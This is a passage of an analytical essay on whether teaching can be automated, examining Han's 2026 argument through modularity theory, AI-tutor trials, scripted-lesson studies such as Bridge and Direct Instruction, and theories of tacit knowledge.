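# Why teaching resists automation: teachers' judgment and the limits of AI tutors

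## What it means to say that teaching cannot be automated

Education researchers have long asked whether machines can take over teaching. Computer programs were choosing lessons for students by the early 1970s. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts, have since made it cheap to build software that converses with students. An AI tutor is software that teaches a student directly, by setting tasks, answering questions or giving feedback. Some researchers and teachers hold that such software can help with parts of a teacher's job but cannot do the job itself, because teaching consists of making judgments about particular students without full information.

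An invented lesson illustrates the claim that teaching cannot be automated. A class of ten-year-olds is adding fractions, and Owen has written 1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7. The answer should be 7/12. His teacher can see that he added the tops and then the bottoms, but it is harder to see why. He may believe that fractions add this way, which would be a misconception, a stable wrong idea that will produce the same error tomorrow. He may know about common denominators but have rushed. Or he may be thinking of a situation where his sum is right, since a player who scores with one shot out of three in one match and one out of four in the next has scored with two out of seven. His written work would look the same in each case, but asking him what his method gives for 1/2 + 1/2 would help to tell them apart.

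The teacher still has to decide whether to ask now. Owen has two more sums to do. If he notices that 2/7 is smaller than the 1/3 he started from, he may learn more from that than from any explanation, but if he doesn't, he will practise the error twice more. Farah, in the next seat, has stopped writing. She could be stuck, bored, finished or upset about something that happened at lunch, and the teacher won't find out which by spending three minutes helping Owen.

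The scene contains three kinds of judgment: reading a student's reasoning, deciding when to intervene, and responding when a student disengages and stops trying. In *Why teaching resists automation in an AI-inundated era*, Han (2026) includes all three among the tasks to leave under teachers' control.

In a short paper published in April 2026, Songhee Han of Florida State University argues that teaching is "professional judgment exercised under uncertainty" and not a set of procedures that can be separated and handed over one at a time. Han's two main reasons are that what a teacher learns in one task feeds into all the others, and that learning depends on states of mind which nobody can fully observe or model. Han accepts AI for some bounded jobs, such as finding course materials or drafting a worksheet for a teacher to revise. But Han argues that better technology will not remove the limit,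 because the unpredictability of learners is not a temporary gap in the science.

Han argues against a picture of teaching as a bundle of steps, in which planning a lesson means selecting and ordering content, feedback means writing comments that match a marking guide, and grading means applying fixed criteria. On this view, if each step is specified well enough, a machine can carry it out for any number of students. Punya Mishra describes a similar view in Education International's *What do teachers do that AI tutors cannot?* (2026), in which learning means receiving information from someone who has it, and a teacher is a means of delivery that a faster and more patient machine could outdo. Mishra sees this view behind a promise made in a 2023 talk by Sal Khan, founder of the online education charity Khan Academy, that every student on the planet could soon have an AI tutor.

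Both descriptions come from critics, and few people may hold the view in such a simple form. Someone can want an AI tutor for every child and still think that teachers do much more than deliver information. The more common position is probably that some steps in teaching are separable enough to delegate. Han rejects much of that too, because he disputes the idea that AI could take over "meaningful portions" of instruction.

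### Four claims in one phrase

"Teaching cannot be automated" may mean that nobody can write teaching down as rules, that no system can guarantee its success, that machines currently teach worse than people, or that people ought not to hand teaching over to machines. The claim appears in all four senses in Han's paper, and each sense needs different evidence.

One meaning of the claim is that teaching cannot be reduced to rules. Han writes that teaching depends on people "in ways that cannot be fully formalized". To formalise a task is to state it so exactly that a procedure could carry it out. Philosophical arguments about know-how bear on this claim, as does the record of people who have tried to write such rules and found where the rules failed. But the claim rules out less than it did thirty years ago, because an LLM has picked up patterns from examples instead of following a list of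 teaching rules that somebody wrote for it. Han acknowledges that current systems can respond flexibly without explicit rules. So a machine might be able to teach Owen to add fractions even if no one can ever write down what his teacher knows.

Han's claim that "instructional effectiveness cannot be guaranteed by automation" is almost certainly correct, but it is just as true of human teachers. The relevant evidence is how differently students respond to the same lesson, and how much of that difference anyone can predict. Owen's teacher may ask exactly the right question and Owen may still write 2/7 on Friday. The lack of a guarantee would distinguish teachers from machines only if teachers cope better when a lesson fails, and somebody would have to test that.

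Comparisons of this sort are needed to test the claim about present performance, the only one of the four that is tied to a particular time. Han says that AI systems "continue to struggle" with the interpretive and relational side of the work. Researchers can check this by measuring what students learn or by examining single decisions. *TutorMoments-Preview*, a test from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), examines single decisions. It replays moments from real mathematics tutoring and scores whether a model gives support or pushes for harder thinking, depending on what experienced teachers thought the moment called for.

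The results on learning so far are mixed. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, found that an hour with an AI tutor raised scores on a graduate admissions test about as much as an hour with a human one. Downes (2026), in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, reports a study in which Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan gave English students aged 16 to 18 hard mathematics questions with a human tutor, an AI tutor or a search engine. The students had an easier time with the human. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes one AI tutor that may have helped struggling middle-school students and another that reduced college students' engagement and hurt their grades. A claim that machines teach worse therefore needs to specify which machine, which students, and what the machine is being compared with. A trained tutor with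 one student is a much harder standard to match than a teacher with thirty, or than no help at all.

No trial can settle whether people ought to hand teaching over to machines. Han holds that judgments like those in Owen's classroom are "better kept under teacher control". Whether they are depends partly on who answers for a bad decision, whether children are owed an adult's attention, and what parents would accept. Test results also matter, because a school that turns down a better tutor has to justify the loss, but they don't settle the question. Even if a machine interpreted Owen's error more accurately than his teacher, there could be good reasons for the teacher to decide what happens next. A machine that teaches worse than a person may still be worth having where no teacher is available. The question is a practical one in Britain, where the government plans to provide AI tutors for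 disadvantaged students while researchers call the evidence base "lacking", according to Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026).

Han observes in the conclusion that AI systems still struggle, then states in the next sentence that automation meets "principled limits". Present struggles are weak evidence of a permanent barrier, though the paper has other arguments for principled limits, which may be good. It is at least as tempting to overstate the case for automation. A trial in which an AI tutor matches a human one is evidence about that tutor, that test and those students, but it doesn't settle whether a school could do without the teacher.

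### The systems at issue

The older kind of AI tutor, the intelligent tutoring system, uses an explicit model of the subject and of what the student knows. For fractions, its designers would list the correct steps and the common wrong ones. When Owen types 2/7, the program matches it to the entry for "add the tops, add the bottoms", lowers its estimate that he understands common denominators, and picks a suitable hint. Northcutt and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which such systems produced learning comparable to human tutoring. But someone has to write all that content by hand, and the program has no entry for an idea the designers did not foresee, such as the shots in two matches.

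An LLM tutor generates each reply from the conversation so far and standing instructions, for instance to ask questions before explaining, rather than from a hand-written list. It can follow Owen into the example about shots, but it relies mostly on what he types, and it can't detect Farah's silence unless the surrounding software reports that she has gone quiet. The instructions matter a great deal because the same model can tutor students or simply give them homework answers. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, an August 2026 brief from the National Student Support Accelerator (NSSA) at Stanford University, similarly distinguishes general-purpose tools, which wait for a question and often just answer it, from tools that developers build around learning goals.

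In supervised AI tutoring, a person checks or edits the AI's messages before the student sees them. One trial in British secondary schools tested this arrangement with LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching. The supervising tutors approved 76.4% of its messages with few or no edits, according to SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes*. They edited the rest more heavily or replaced them, so what those students learned cannot be credited to the AI alone. The NSSA brief also describes a looser arrangement, where the student works directly with the AI and a person steps in when needed.

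With AI assistants for teachers, the student works with a human throughout. Tutor CoPilot, which Stanford researchers studied, gives guidance to a human tutor during a typed session, and the tutor decides what to send. It is not an AI tutor by the definition above, though news coverage often groups it with AI tutors. The evidence for the two differs. The NSSA brief rates live human tutoring as highly effective, calls the research on human tutors with AI support promising but young, and lists the effectiveness of AI-only tutoring as unknown. The brief appeared a month before Northcutt and colleagues published their results.

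### How to read a trial

Most of the useful evidence on learning comes from randomised trials, which assign people or classes to conditions by chance. This spreads keen students, who would do well with any tutor, across all the conditions, so researchers can credit a difference in outcome to the condition.

Northcutt and colleagues recruited students, mostly aged 18 to 23, and randomly assigned them to spend an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Everyone took a 27-question test beforehand and a different test of the same length afterwards, with questions in the style of the GRE, the American exam for entry to graduate school. The analysis covered 2,383 students. Those with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers. They improved by 0.58 points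 less than students with a human tutor, with an uncertainty range from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more.

Points on one test mean little on another, so researchers usually convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' results spread. An effect of 0.25 SD moves a student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. Northcutt and colleagues put 0.25 SD at 4.09 points, which makes the benefit of AI tutoring over the videos a little under 0.4 SD. Their SD measures the spread of students' improvements, whereas many trials use the spread of scores, so the two kinds of figures should not be compared without a conversion.

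The definition of "equivalent" also uses the SD. A trial that finds no clear difference may have been too small to find one, so to show equivalence, the whole range of uncertainty has to fit inside a margin, in this case 0.25 SD either way. It did for the whole exam and for the mathematical half, but not for the verbal half. The margin is generous, because 4.09 points is two-thirds of what AI tutoring added over watching videos, and an AI tutor could in principle do much worse than a human and still count as equivalent. The result was stronger than the margin requires, since the range puts the AI tutors at worst about 2.2 points behind.

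Interpreting a trial's result also requires knowing how much students used the tool and whether they had it during the final test. A trial's average normally includes everyone who was offered the tool, so a tutor that works well for those who open it can show no effect. In the two trials of an AI reading platform in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the elementary pupils left to work independently never used it, despite dedicated session time. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found that AI tools clearly improve students' work while students have access to them, but that effects are mixed once students work without them. Their review drew on a repository of more than 800 papers, of which 20 gave strong causal evidence. None of those 20 was a high-quality study of students in American schools, and much of the research involved adults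 or a single short session.

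## Whether teaching can be divided into separate tasks

Han argues that most of the teaching work that matters cannot be given to a machine one task at a time without harming the rest, because teaching is "inherently non-modular". A school that buys one program to mark homework, another to write worksheets and a third to set practice questions is assuming the opposite. The term "non-modular" comes from the study of engineering and of firms, where it has a more exact meaning than "complicated".

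### Modules and interfaces

*Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006), which Han cites for the idea, defines modularising a product or process as splitting up its elements and assigning them to modules under a formal plan. Engineers do this to keep complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel and to allow for an uncertain future. The last reason would appeal to a school, because if marking is a module, the school can replace its marking software next year without changing anything else.

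Baldwin (2007), in *Where do transactions come from?*, defines a module as a group of tasks that depend heavily on one another and only minimally on tasks in other modules. Her example is a medieval smithy that supplies a kitchen. Each has five workers, and each worker at some point hands materials, energy or information to everyone else on their team, which makes 20 one-way links within each team. The only link between the teams is the finished pot hook that the smithy gives the kitchen. The smith doesn't need to know how to cook, because both sides already know what a pot hook is and can agree on its size and shape.

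Baldwin calls such a place a thin crossing point. She contrasts it with the thick crossing point between a firm designing a laptop and another designing its disk drive. The designers at the two firms keep needing things from each other, and their exchanges include questions with no known answer and proposals of uncertain value. Leaving out a single exchange may drastically reduce the value of the finished computer.

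When a job is divided into modules, the interface between two modules is the information that one must pass to the other. Modules can depend on each other as long as the interface stays small. Some of what they need from each other can also be settled in advance. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* describes "design rules" that the makers of separate modules must follow for the modules to work together. A school curriculum is a little like a set of design rules, because it lets a teacher of ten-year-olds plan the year without asking last year's teacher about every lesson.

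The social scientist Herbert Simon had earlier treated separability as a matter of degree. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he described "nearly decomposable" systems, whose parts interact weakly but not negligibly. He imagined a building with perfect outside insulation, good insulation between rooms, and poor insulation between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within each room even out after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

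Simon concluded that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and depends on them only in an aggregate way over a long one. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building.

Planning next month's lessons seems easy to separate from helping a student with today's math problem. The planner can work for weeks without hearing about that student, and then needs only a summary, such as the share of the class who can't yet find a common denominator. Explaining a step to the student and watching how he responds are harder to separate, because each affects the other every few seconds. If this is right, the promising places to divide teaching are between tasks where information moves slowly and a summary is enough.

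### What passes between teaching tasks

Han thinks teaching can be divided into separate tasks in fewer places than it seems, because planning, explanation, feedback and assessment depend on information from one another. Assessment informs explanation, feedback shapes later planning, and a teacher's relationship with students affects how they interpret what the teacher does. A plan that works with one group may fail with another that has different prior knowledge or classroom dynamics. A comment may fit the marking guide but not help the student, because it doesn't account for their confidence or mood when they receive it.

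Han concedes that complexity and dependence on context do not by themselves rule out modularity, since people organise many complex systems in modules. Han's objection is that information flows between the tasks of teaching. But information passes between the parts of every modular system, so whether teaching can be divided depends on how much has to pass between its tasks.

Suppose half the errors in a pile of fractions homework are slips and half come from misconceptions. A program can send one of two kinds of feedback. Feedback A points to the wrong line for the student to check, which fixes 80% of slips but only 10% of misconceptions. Feedback B explains again what a denominator means, which fixes 70% of misconceptions but only 40% of slips, perhaps because students who already understand the idea skim the explanation.

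| Comment sent, per 100 errors | Slips repaired (of 50) | Misconceptions repaired (of 50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to everyone | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| B to everyone | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| A for slips, B for misconceptions | 40 | 35 | 75 |

A developer who worked on the feedback program alone would choose B, which repairs only 55% of errors. Which comment is better depends on which error the student has made, so the quality of the feedback depends on the assessment, as Han says. But the two tasks can still be separated if whoever assesses the work labels each error "slip" or "misconception". With correct labels, the feedback program can repair 75% of errors without any other information about the student. If the labels are equally accurate for both kinds of error, they only need to be right more than 60% of the time to do better than sending B to everyone.

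Han's argument therefore also depends on the claim that the information one teaching task must pass to another is too rich to specify. In Baldwin's terms, the crossing points between teaching tasks would have to be thick. Han's examples make this plausible. If ten yes-or-no facts about a student all affected which comment would work, and the effect of each depended on the others, the designer would need a suitable comment for each of 1,024 possible cases. Teachers may also rely on tacit knowledge, which they can use but not fully put into words.

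Han does not measure how rich the interface is. In the LLM studies Han cites, automated graders roughly matched people's overall scoring but often undervalued good work that relied on reasonable inference. This is a reason to doubt the machine's assessment, but it doesn't show that a good assessment would be useless to whoever wrote the feedback.

A more direct test would have teachers give feedback to students they had never met, using increasingly detailed notes about them, and compare it with feedback from the students' own teacher. If half a page of notes closed most of the gap, little enough information would have to pass between the tasks for them to be divided in practice. If the gap stayed wide even with very long notes, Han would have a much stronger case.

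The answer may also change with the technology. Baldwin notes that people can sometimes redesign a thick crossing point into a thin one, and that the divisions in a system of production shift as knowledge and technology change. With older software, a designer had to decide in advance which facts about a student the program could receive. An LLM can take a teacher's note in ordinary prose, such as "Owen knows about common denominators but rushes when Farah finishes first," even if no designer foresaw that kind of information. But the teacher has to write the note, and spending two minutes on each of thirty students takes an hour. Baldwin counts the work of defining what crosses a boundary among the burdens of having one, and in teaching that work could use up the time that delegation was meant to save.

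### One system for the whole job

If Han is right that far too much information passes between assessing, explaining and giving feedback for anyone to write down, a school would be unwise to give the feedback to a machine and leave the rest to a teacher. But that wouldn't mean a person has to do all three. Baldwin advises keeping dense, complicated exchanges inside one zone where nobody has to define and price each transfer. That is a reason to keep the tasks together, whether a person or a machine does them.

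When an LLM tutor sets a problem, reads the answer, explains the mistake and chooses the next problem in one conversation, no one has to specify how to pass its diagnosis to a separate feedback step. The AI tutors that roughly matched human tutors in Northcutt and colleagues' trial worked in much this way, with no human tutor to hand over to.

Non-modularity is therefore a stronger objection to modest proposals, in which a machine takes one task out of the middle of a teacher's work, than to ambitious ones. This is awkward for Han, who accepts some modest proposals, such as having a machine draft worksheets or routine messages. Han replies that the value of these drafts still depends on how the teacher interprets and adapts them. That is reasonable, since a teacher can inspect and change a draft worksheet before it does any harm. But Han thereby concedes that some tasks can be separated fairly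 easily from the rest of teaching, and leaves open how many.

A defender of Han could reply that no AI tutor does the whole job, because even one that handles everything within a mathematics session misses what happens outside it. Farah may have stopped writing because of something that happened at lunch, which her teacher saw and the tutor didn't. To do without an interface altogether, the system would have to be present for the rest of her day. Otherwise, somebody would have to tell it what it had missed. This probably matters less for an adult preparing for an admissions test, whose tutor may need to know very little about the rest of their life, than for a six-year-old.

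Han's other main argument, about students' hidden states of mind, does apply to a machine that does all of a teacher's work. But if that argument succeeds, it succeeds however the work is divided, so the claim that teaching can't be divided into separate tasks adds little to it.

### Lessons written by someone else

Schools have divided teaching for decades by having some people write lessons word for word and others deliver them. If planning can't be separated from the rest of teaching, these scripted lessons should work poorly.

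Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost private schools in Kenya, scripted lessons more than most. Its central staff wrote lesson guides that teachers read from tablets. The guides specified what to say and when to erase the blackboard, walk around the class or praise a pupil. Gray-Lobe, Keats and colleagues (2022), in *Can Education be Standardized?*, used a scholarship lottery to measure what pupils gained from attending. A charity offered 10,000 two-year scholarships, and 25,898 eligible children applied.

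Winning a scholarship raised a child's chance of attending Bridge by about 35 percentage points. Many winners went elsewhere and some losers enrolled, so the researchers scaled up the difference in scores between the two groups to estimate the effect of attending. In the main primary sample, where most children would otherwise have gone to public schools, winners scored an average of 0.29 SD higher than losers, whether or not they attended Bridge. For children who attended because of the scholarship, two years at Bridge added an estimated 0.81 SD. The corresponding figures for pre-primary children were 0.47 and 1.35 SD.

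Those effects are measured in standard deviations (SD) of fourth-grade pupils' scores. When measured in standard deviations for each child's own starting grade, they shrink to 0.61 and 0.83 SD, still larger than at least 90% of the effects in a review of education research that the paper uses for comparison.

Several of the findings bear on Han's point that a plan suited to one group may fail with another. Bridge used centrally written guides in 405 schools, and the researchers could not rule out that its effect was the same in all of them, though the test was weak because there were few children at each school. A second method, which needed stronger assumptions, put the average primary gain at about 0.9 of an extra year of schooling and the standard deviation between schools at about 0.34 of a year, so even schools near the bottom of the range probably helped. Weaker pupils gained more than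 stronger ones. Bridge pupils and parents were also more likely than those at other schools to report teaching or materials that met the child's individual needs, contrary to what critics of scripts would predict.

The gains do not seem to come from memorisation. Bridge's primary pupils were still 0.80 of a year ahead when the researchers dropped questions that might test only recall. Bridge pupils did no better or worse than other pupils on a creativity test that asked for as many uses of a spoon as possible.

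It is much less clear that the scripts caused the gains. Head teachers at Bridge checked on teachers twice a day and watched one full lesson daily. Primary classes averaged 20 pupils, against 34 in public schools, and pupils had a longer day and more Saturday lessons. The researchers estimate that class size explains less than a fifth of the effect. Longer days can't explain all of it, because pupils in the upper primary grades gained between half a year and a year although their school day was no longer than elsewhere. But the lottery compared whole schools, so it cannot isolate the scripts' effect.

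The competing schools were also weak. Earlier surveys of Kenyan schools found teachers absent from class on 47% of unannounced visits, and pupils can learn more from even a mediocre scripted lesson than they do when their teacher is absent. Against other private schools, the researchers' preferred estimate puts Bridge 0.89 of a year ahead, but it is only marginally significant, and another method puts the difference near zero.

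When the study appeared, a group of civil society organisations warned that some people would use it to justify for-profit schools and scripted teaching (GI-ESCR, *Civil society organisations highlight limitations of new study on Bridge International Academies*, 2022). Gray-Lobe and colleagues say they did not set out to evaluate Bridge as a whole and have only limited evidence on complaints about pay, registration and children's safety. Bridge's parent company has since closed most of the Kenyan schools and now mainly supplies its system to governments, whose public teachers have ordinary qualifications and pay. A trial in those public schools would better show what scripts can do for trained teachers.

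Direct Instruction, a family of scripted programmes that Siegfried Engelmann and colleagues began developing in the United States in the 1960s, has a much longer record. The developers try out each script on small groups, then in schools, and revise it to fix problems that teachers report. *The Effectiveness of Direct Instruction Curricula* (Stockard, Wood and colleagues, 2018) combined 328 studies from 1966 to 2016, containing 3,999 effects. On average, students in Direct Instruction did 0.54 SD better than those in comparison groups. The advantage was 0.51 SD in reading, 0.55 in mathematics and 0.66 in spelling.

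The average effect on attitudes, self-esteem and behaviour was 0.33 SD. After the researchers adjusted for differences between studies, it fell to 0.14 SD and was no longer statistically significant. If scripts harmed teachers' relationships with students, one would expect to see it in these outcomes, but both estimates are positive.

There is reason to treat the average with some caution. Only about a fifth of the effects came from studies that assigned students at random or matched them individually, and in reading, randomised designs gave results about 0.2 SD lower than other designs after adjustment. The authors also did some of the work while employed part-time by the National Institute for Direct Instruction, which supports schools that use the programmes. Still, subtracting 0.2 SD from the reading figure would leave a respectable effect for a method in which teachers don't choose the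 wording of their lessons.

Direct Instruction also shows how designers can make an interface thinner. The programme uses a placement test to decide where a student starts, and later tests to decide whether the student has mastered the material and can move on. The results serve the same purpose as the labels in the fractions example. The designers also choose and order examples to prevent misconceptions, on the theory that learning a new idea is far easier than unlearning a wrong one. If that works, diagnosis becomes less important. If better lessons cut misconceptions from half of all errors to a tenth, for example, sending feedback A to everyone would repair 73% of errors. Labelling each error would raise that to 79%, a gain of 6 percentage points instead of the earlier 20.

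Han could reply that people delivered all these scripts. In "check, respond, leave", a routine Bridge taught its teachers, the teacher looks at a pupil's work, gives quick spoken feedback and moves to the next pupil. The routine sets the order of these steps, but the teacher still has to see what is wrong and say something useful about it. Stockard and colleagues compare the teacher to an actor who brings a personal approach to a role. They argue that teachers can pay more attention to how students respond when the wording is already settled.

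Bridge teachers did not always follow the scripts. In a 2016 survey by Education International and Kenya's national teachers' union, cited by Gray-Lobe and colleagues, 52.4% of Bridge teachers said they always followed the guides, 14.3% said they did most of the time, and 33% said they did only "from time to time". Teachers' judgment may have helped most when they departed from the guides, or pupils might have learned more if they hadn't, and the lottery results can't show which. The scripts also relied on judgment, because Bridge paid a small number of highly skilled staff many times a teacher's salary to develop its standard practices.

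There is fairly good evidence that one group of people can design lessons and another can teach them, at least for basic school subjects. This counts against Han's view that planning is one of the tasks that resist separation. It also fits Simon's account, because lesson designers can receive information from the classroom slowly and in summary. Bridge tested pupils up to seven times a year in each subject and used the results to refine its guides. But these studies provide very little evidence about dividing face-to-face work, where a teacher reads an answer and decides what to say next.

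### Adding up the tasks

Estimates of how far AI could affect an occupation usually treat its tasks as separable. An analyst lists the tasks in a job, judges what share of each one AI could do or speed up, weights that share by the task's portion of working hours, and adds the results to get the job's exposure to AI.

A teacher might work 50 hours a week, with 25 in class and the rest spent on planning, marking and administration. If AI could do half of the work outside the classroom, that would be 12.5 hours, or an exposure of 25%. If a program marks the homework and returns only a score, Owen's teacher may never see that he wrote 2/7, and the next lesson will be worse. If the program also reports that six students are adding denominators, the lesson may be better than before. Exposure is 25% in both cases because the formula counts only the hours spent on each task, not how one task affects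 another.

The McKinsey Global Institute added up activities in this way in *A Future That Works* (2017) and estimated that the technology of the time could automate 27% of working time in educational services, the lowest share of any sector it examined. The estimate predates LLMs and is now mainly of historical interest.

*Working with AI* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, compared the activities that make up each occupation with what people did in 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant, and gave each occupation a score. A high score means that AI can help with, or carry out, many of the activities in a job. College-level teachers of business, economics and library science were among the 40 highest-scoring occupations, but schoolteachers were not. The scores don't measure how well economics students would learn if their lecturer stopped doing those activities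 and kept the others.

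## Whether a teacher's judgment can be written down or learned from examples

An analyst can list "give feedback on fractions homework" among a teacher's tasks without knowing how a good teacher decides what to write, but a programmer has to know this to write explicit instructions for the task. An LLM learns from examples, so it might pick up judgment that no teacher has ever explained, if enough of that judgment shows in what teachers write.

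### Uncertainty in the job itself

Han's view of teaching as judgment under uncertainty has a long history in research on schools. In *Schoolteacher*, first published in 1975, the sociologist Dan Lortie (2002) gave a chapter to the "endemic uncertainties" of the work. Lortie also stressed that teachers' main rewards come from getting through to students, so they rely on students for their sense of whether they are good at the job.

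In *Teaching Practice* (2024), an essay from the 1980s, David Cohen grouped teaching with psychotherapy and organisational consulting as practices of "human improvement". People in these jobs promise a result that they can't define precisely, and they often can't say why they succeeded or failed. They also can't produce the result alone, because the student or patient has to do much of the work. David Labaree pointed out in *On the Nature of Teaching and Teacher Education* (2000) that a surgeon can operate on someone who is asleep, but a teacher needs the student's cooperation.

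Labaree added other sources of uncertainty. So many things affect how a student responds to a teacher that advice about teaching holds only if everything else is equal. A spelling test can measure whether a child learned this week's words, but the outcomes that matter most, such as whether the child becomes a responsible adult, appear years later. Society wants schools to produce good citizens, productive workers and people who can compete for the best jobs, and these aims call for different kinds of teaching. Teachers also can't be sure whether their client is the student, the parents or the community that pays.

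Cohen noticed that teachers can reduce the uncertainty by aiming lower. Success at memorising the times tables is easy to define and check. A lesson on why multiplication works may give the child more, but it is more likely to fail and harder to judge. The designers of an AI tutor face the same choice. If they built a program that drilled times tables very well, they would avoid most of the uncertainty Cohen describes by choosing an easy target.

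Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much of a teacher's judgment can be written down. The philosopher Donald Schön (1983) argued against "Technical Rationality", the view that professionals apply scientific knowledge to reach fixed ends. He was interested in what he called reflection-in-action, which the Scottish charity Iriss, in *The reflective practitioner*, compares to thinking on our feet. When something surprises a professional, they try an experiment that changes the situation and leads to a new understanding of it. Owen's teacher might expect him to say that 1/2 + 1/2 makes 2/4. If he says "one, obviously", she learns that he doesn't use his method everywhere, and she can ask him what is different about 1/3 + 1/4, a question she had no reason to plan before she heard his answer.

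Shavelson and Stern took almost the opposite approach in *Research on Teachers' Pedagogical Thoughts, Judgments, Decisions, and Behavior* (1981). They reviewed a decade of studies and recommended that researchers draw up a taxonomy of critical teaching decisions, then move from describing teachers' decisions to training teachers in strategies for making them. Han cites their review for the idea that judgment ties the tasks of teaching together, but Shavelson and Stern seem to have expected that researchers could sort much of that judgment into types and teach it. Robert Floden and Christopher Clark took a position in between in 1988. They thought that training could reduce some of a teacher's uncertainty and should prepare teachers to live with the rest.

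Most of these difficulties would remain if a machine did the teaching. An AI tutor can't learn fractions on Farah's behalf, see how she turns out at thirty, or settle what schools are for. The case against automation therefore also requires that people have some way of coping with uncertainty that a machine can't acquire.

### Knowing more than we can tell

Tacit knowledge is the most obvious candidate for the part of a teacher's judgment that can't be written down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Similarly, a teacher may sense that a student is about to give up but be unable to say which signs they noticed.

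The economist David Autor named this "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014 and used it to explain which jobs had resisted automation. Programmers can only write down steps that somebody can explain. Computers took over much of bookkeeping because people can state its rules. Work that needs common sense, flexibility or judgment proved much harder to automate.

Autor also described two ways around the paradox. One is to simplify the surroundings so that a machine needs less judgment, as engineers do in factories. Direct Instruction, the scripted teaching programme, similarly orders examples so that fewer misconceptions arise. The other is to let the machine learn from examples. People who can't explain how they recognise faces can still label ten thousand photographs for a machine to learn from, and a teacher's written feedback can serve the same purpose even if she can't explain how she decided what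 to write.

There is an older reason to doubt that examples are enough. Lortie pointed out that future teachers have spent years watching teachers as students, and so feel they know the job. But Labaree explains that this "apprenticeship of observation" shows them a lot about what teachers do and almost nothing about why. They don't see the alternatives a teacher considered and rejected. An LLM that learns from lesson transcripts is in a similar position, although it can study far more lessons than any student sits through.

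### Whether teaching requires a complete model of the mind

Han's argument about students' hidden states of mind would apply even if teachers could explain everything they know. Its conclusion is that "fully solving" teaching would require fully solving the human mind. The steps are roughly these:

1. Whether teaching works depends on students' states of mind, such as interest, anxiety, trust and their sense of their own competence, and on how the teacher responds to them.
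2. Teachers can observe these states only in part, and the states change with the situation.
3. Nobody will ever be able to specify or predict them completely, because they depend on each student's experience and on what things mean to that student at the time.
4. A system could fully automate teaching only if somebody could specify or predict them completely.
5. Therefore, no system can fully automate teaching.

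The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the third is plausible, at least with the word "completely" in it. Han supports the third with situated expectancy-value theory, in which students' engagement depends on whether they expect to succeed and how much they value the task, both of which vary with the setting. Under this theory, it is normal for students to give up on things they care about or to persist with work they don't understand. But a theory that leads researchers to expect such behaviour also makes students somewhat more predictable, and Han writes that learning remains "partially unpredictable".

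The fourth premise is the weak one. Han doesn't state it outright, but the conclusion depends on it. Human teachers have no complete model of their students either, so if teaching required one, nobody could teach. A defender of the argument has to explain why a machine would need a complete model when a person doesn't.

When programmers wrote all the rules, a decent explanation for why teaching resisted automation was that a teacher could improvise when a student had an unexpected idea and a program couldn't. That explanation is much weaker for a system that learns from examples. A spam filter catches most junk mail without a full theory of the people who send it. Suppose that when Farah stops writing, Owen's teacher identifies the reason correctly six times out of ten. The teacher is far from having a complete model of Farah, and so is a program that is right five times out of ten, or seven.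 The argument that nobody can model a student completely applies to both of them, so it can't show which is closer to doing so.

A better version of the fourth premise would be that people have a kind of partial knowledge that machines can't get. Owen's teacher was once ten years old, and she knows from experience how it feels to give a wrong answer in front of the class. Han comes close to this view, saying that students who misjudge their own understanding often need other humans to recognise what is going wrong. Perhaps no amount of text can make up for never having been a child. But many people have written about being embarrassed at school, and it is hard to say in advance how much a machine trained on their accounts would miss. To find out, researchers would have to compare how well teachers and machines understand the same students.

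Han accepts that AI can respond flexibly without explicit rules, but replies that an adaptive response is not the same as support for learning. Support depends on how the student uses the response over time, including whether they understand more, revise their work and stay engaged.

This warning is fair, since a reply can be correct and kind and still not help Owen if he just nods and copies it down. But the same is true of his teacher's replies. Once the argument depends on whether students learn, it is a prediction about what trials will find, and it can no longer show that automation must fail. The trial in which AI tutors roughly matched human ones is weak evidence against that prediction, because it measured what students learned in a single hour and Han is concerned with much longer periods.

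Han also says that no one can fully assess the support teachers give from the quality of a reply or from "learners' final observable outcomes". It is reasonable to want more than a final test score, and researchers could check whether students correct their own work, attempt harder problems a month later, and choose the subject again the following year. But if those measures don't count either, no evidence could favour the machine or the teacher.

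### Four teachers explain their decisions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford tried to get experienced teachers to put their judgment into words. For *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2023), they worked with four maths teachers who each had at least six years' experience. They used cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods for working out how experts think. The material was a set of conversations from an online tutoring service for American children in first to fifth grade, most of whom attended schools with many low-income families. In each conversation, a child had typed a wrong answer and a novice tutor had replied.

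Two of the teachers rewrote the novices' replies to make them more useful and caring. Every week for several months, they discussed with a researcher what they had noticed about each mistake, how they wanted to react and why. The researchers used their answers to draw up a three-step model of how a teacher decides to respond. The teacher infers the type of error, chooses a strategy, and identifies the intention behind that strategy, with a list of options for each step. The error might be a guess or a careless mistake, the strategy might be to ask a question or simplify the problem, and the intention might be to diagnose the mistake or motivate the student. The other two teachers then tried the model and found it easy to use.

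The menus contain 6 types of error, 10 strategies and 10 intentions, not counting "other" and "none of the above". That makes 600 possible combinations, but they still leave out a lot. The types of error describe how well the student understands, not what the student was thinking. Owen's 2/7 might go down as "misinterpreted the question" or "has the right idea", and someone reading either label wouldn't learn about the shots in two matches. Wang and colleagues chose general labels so that tutors who weren't experts in maths could use them.

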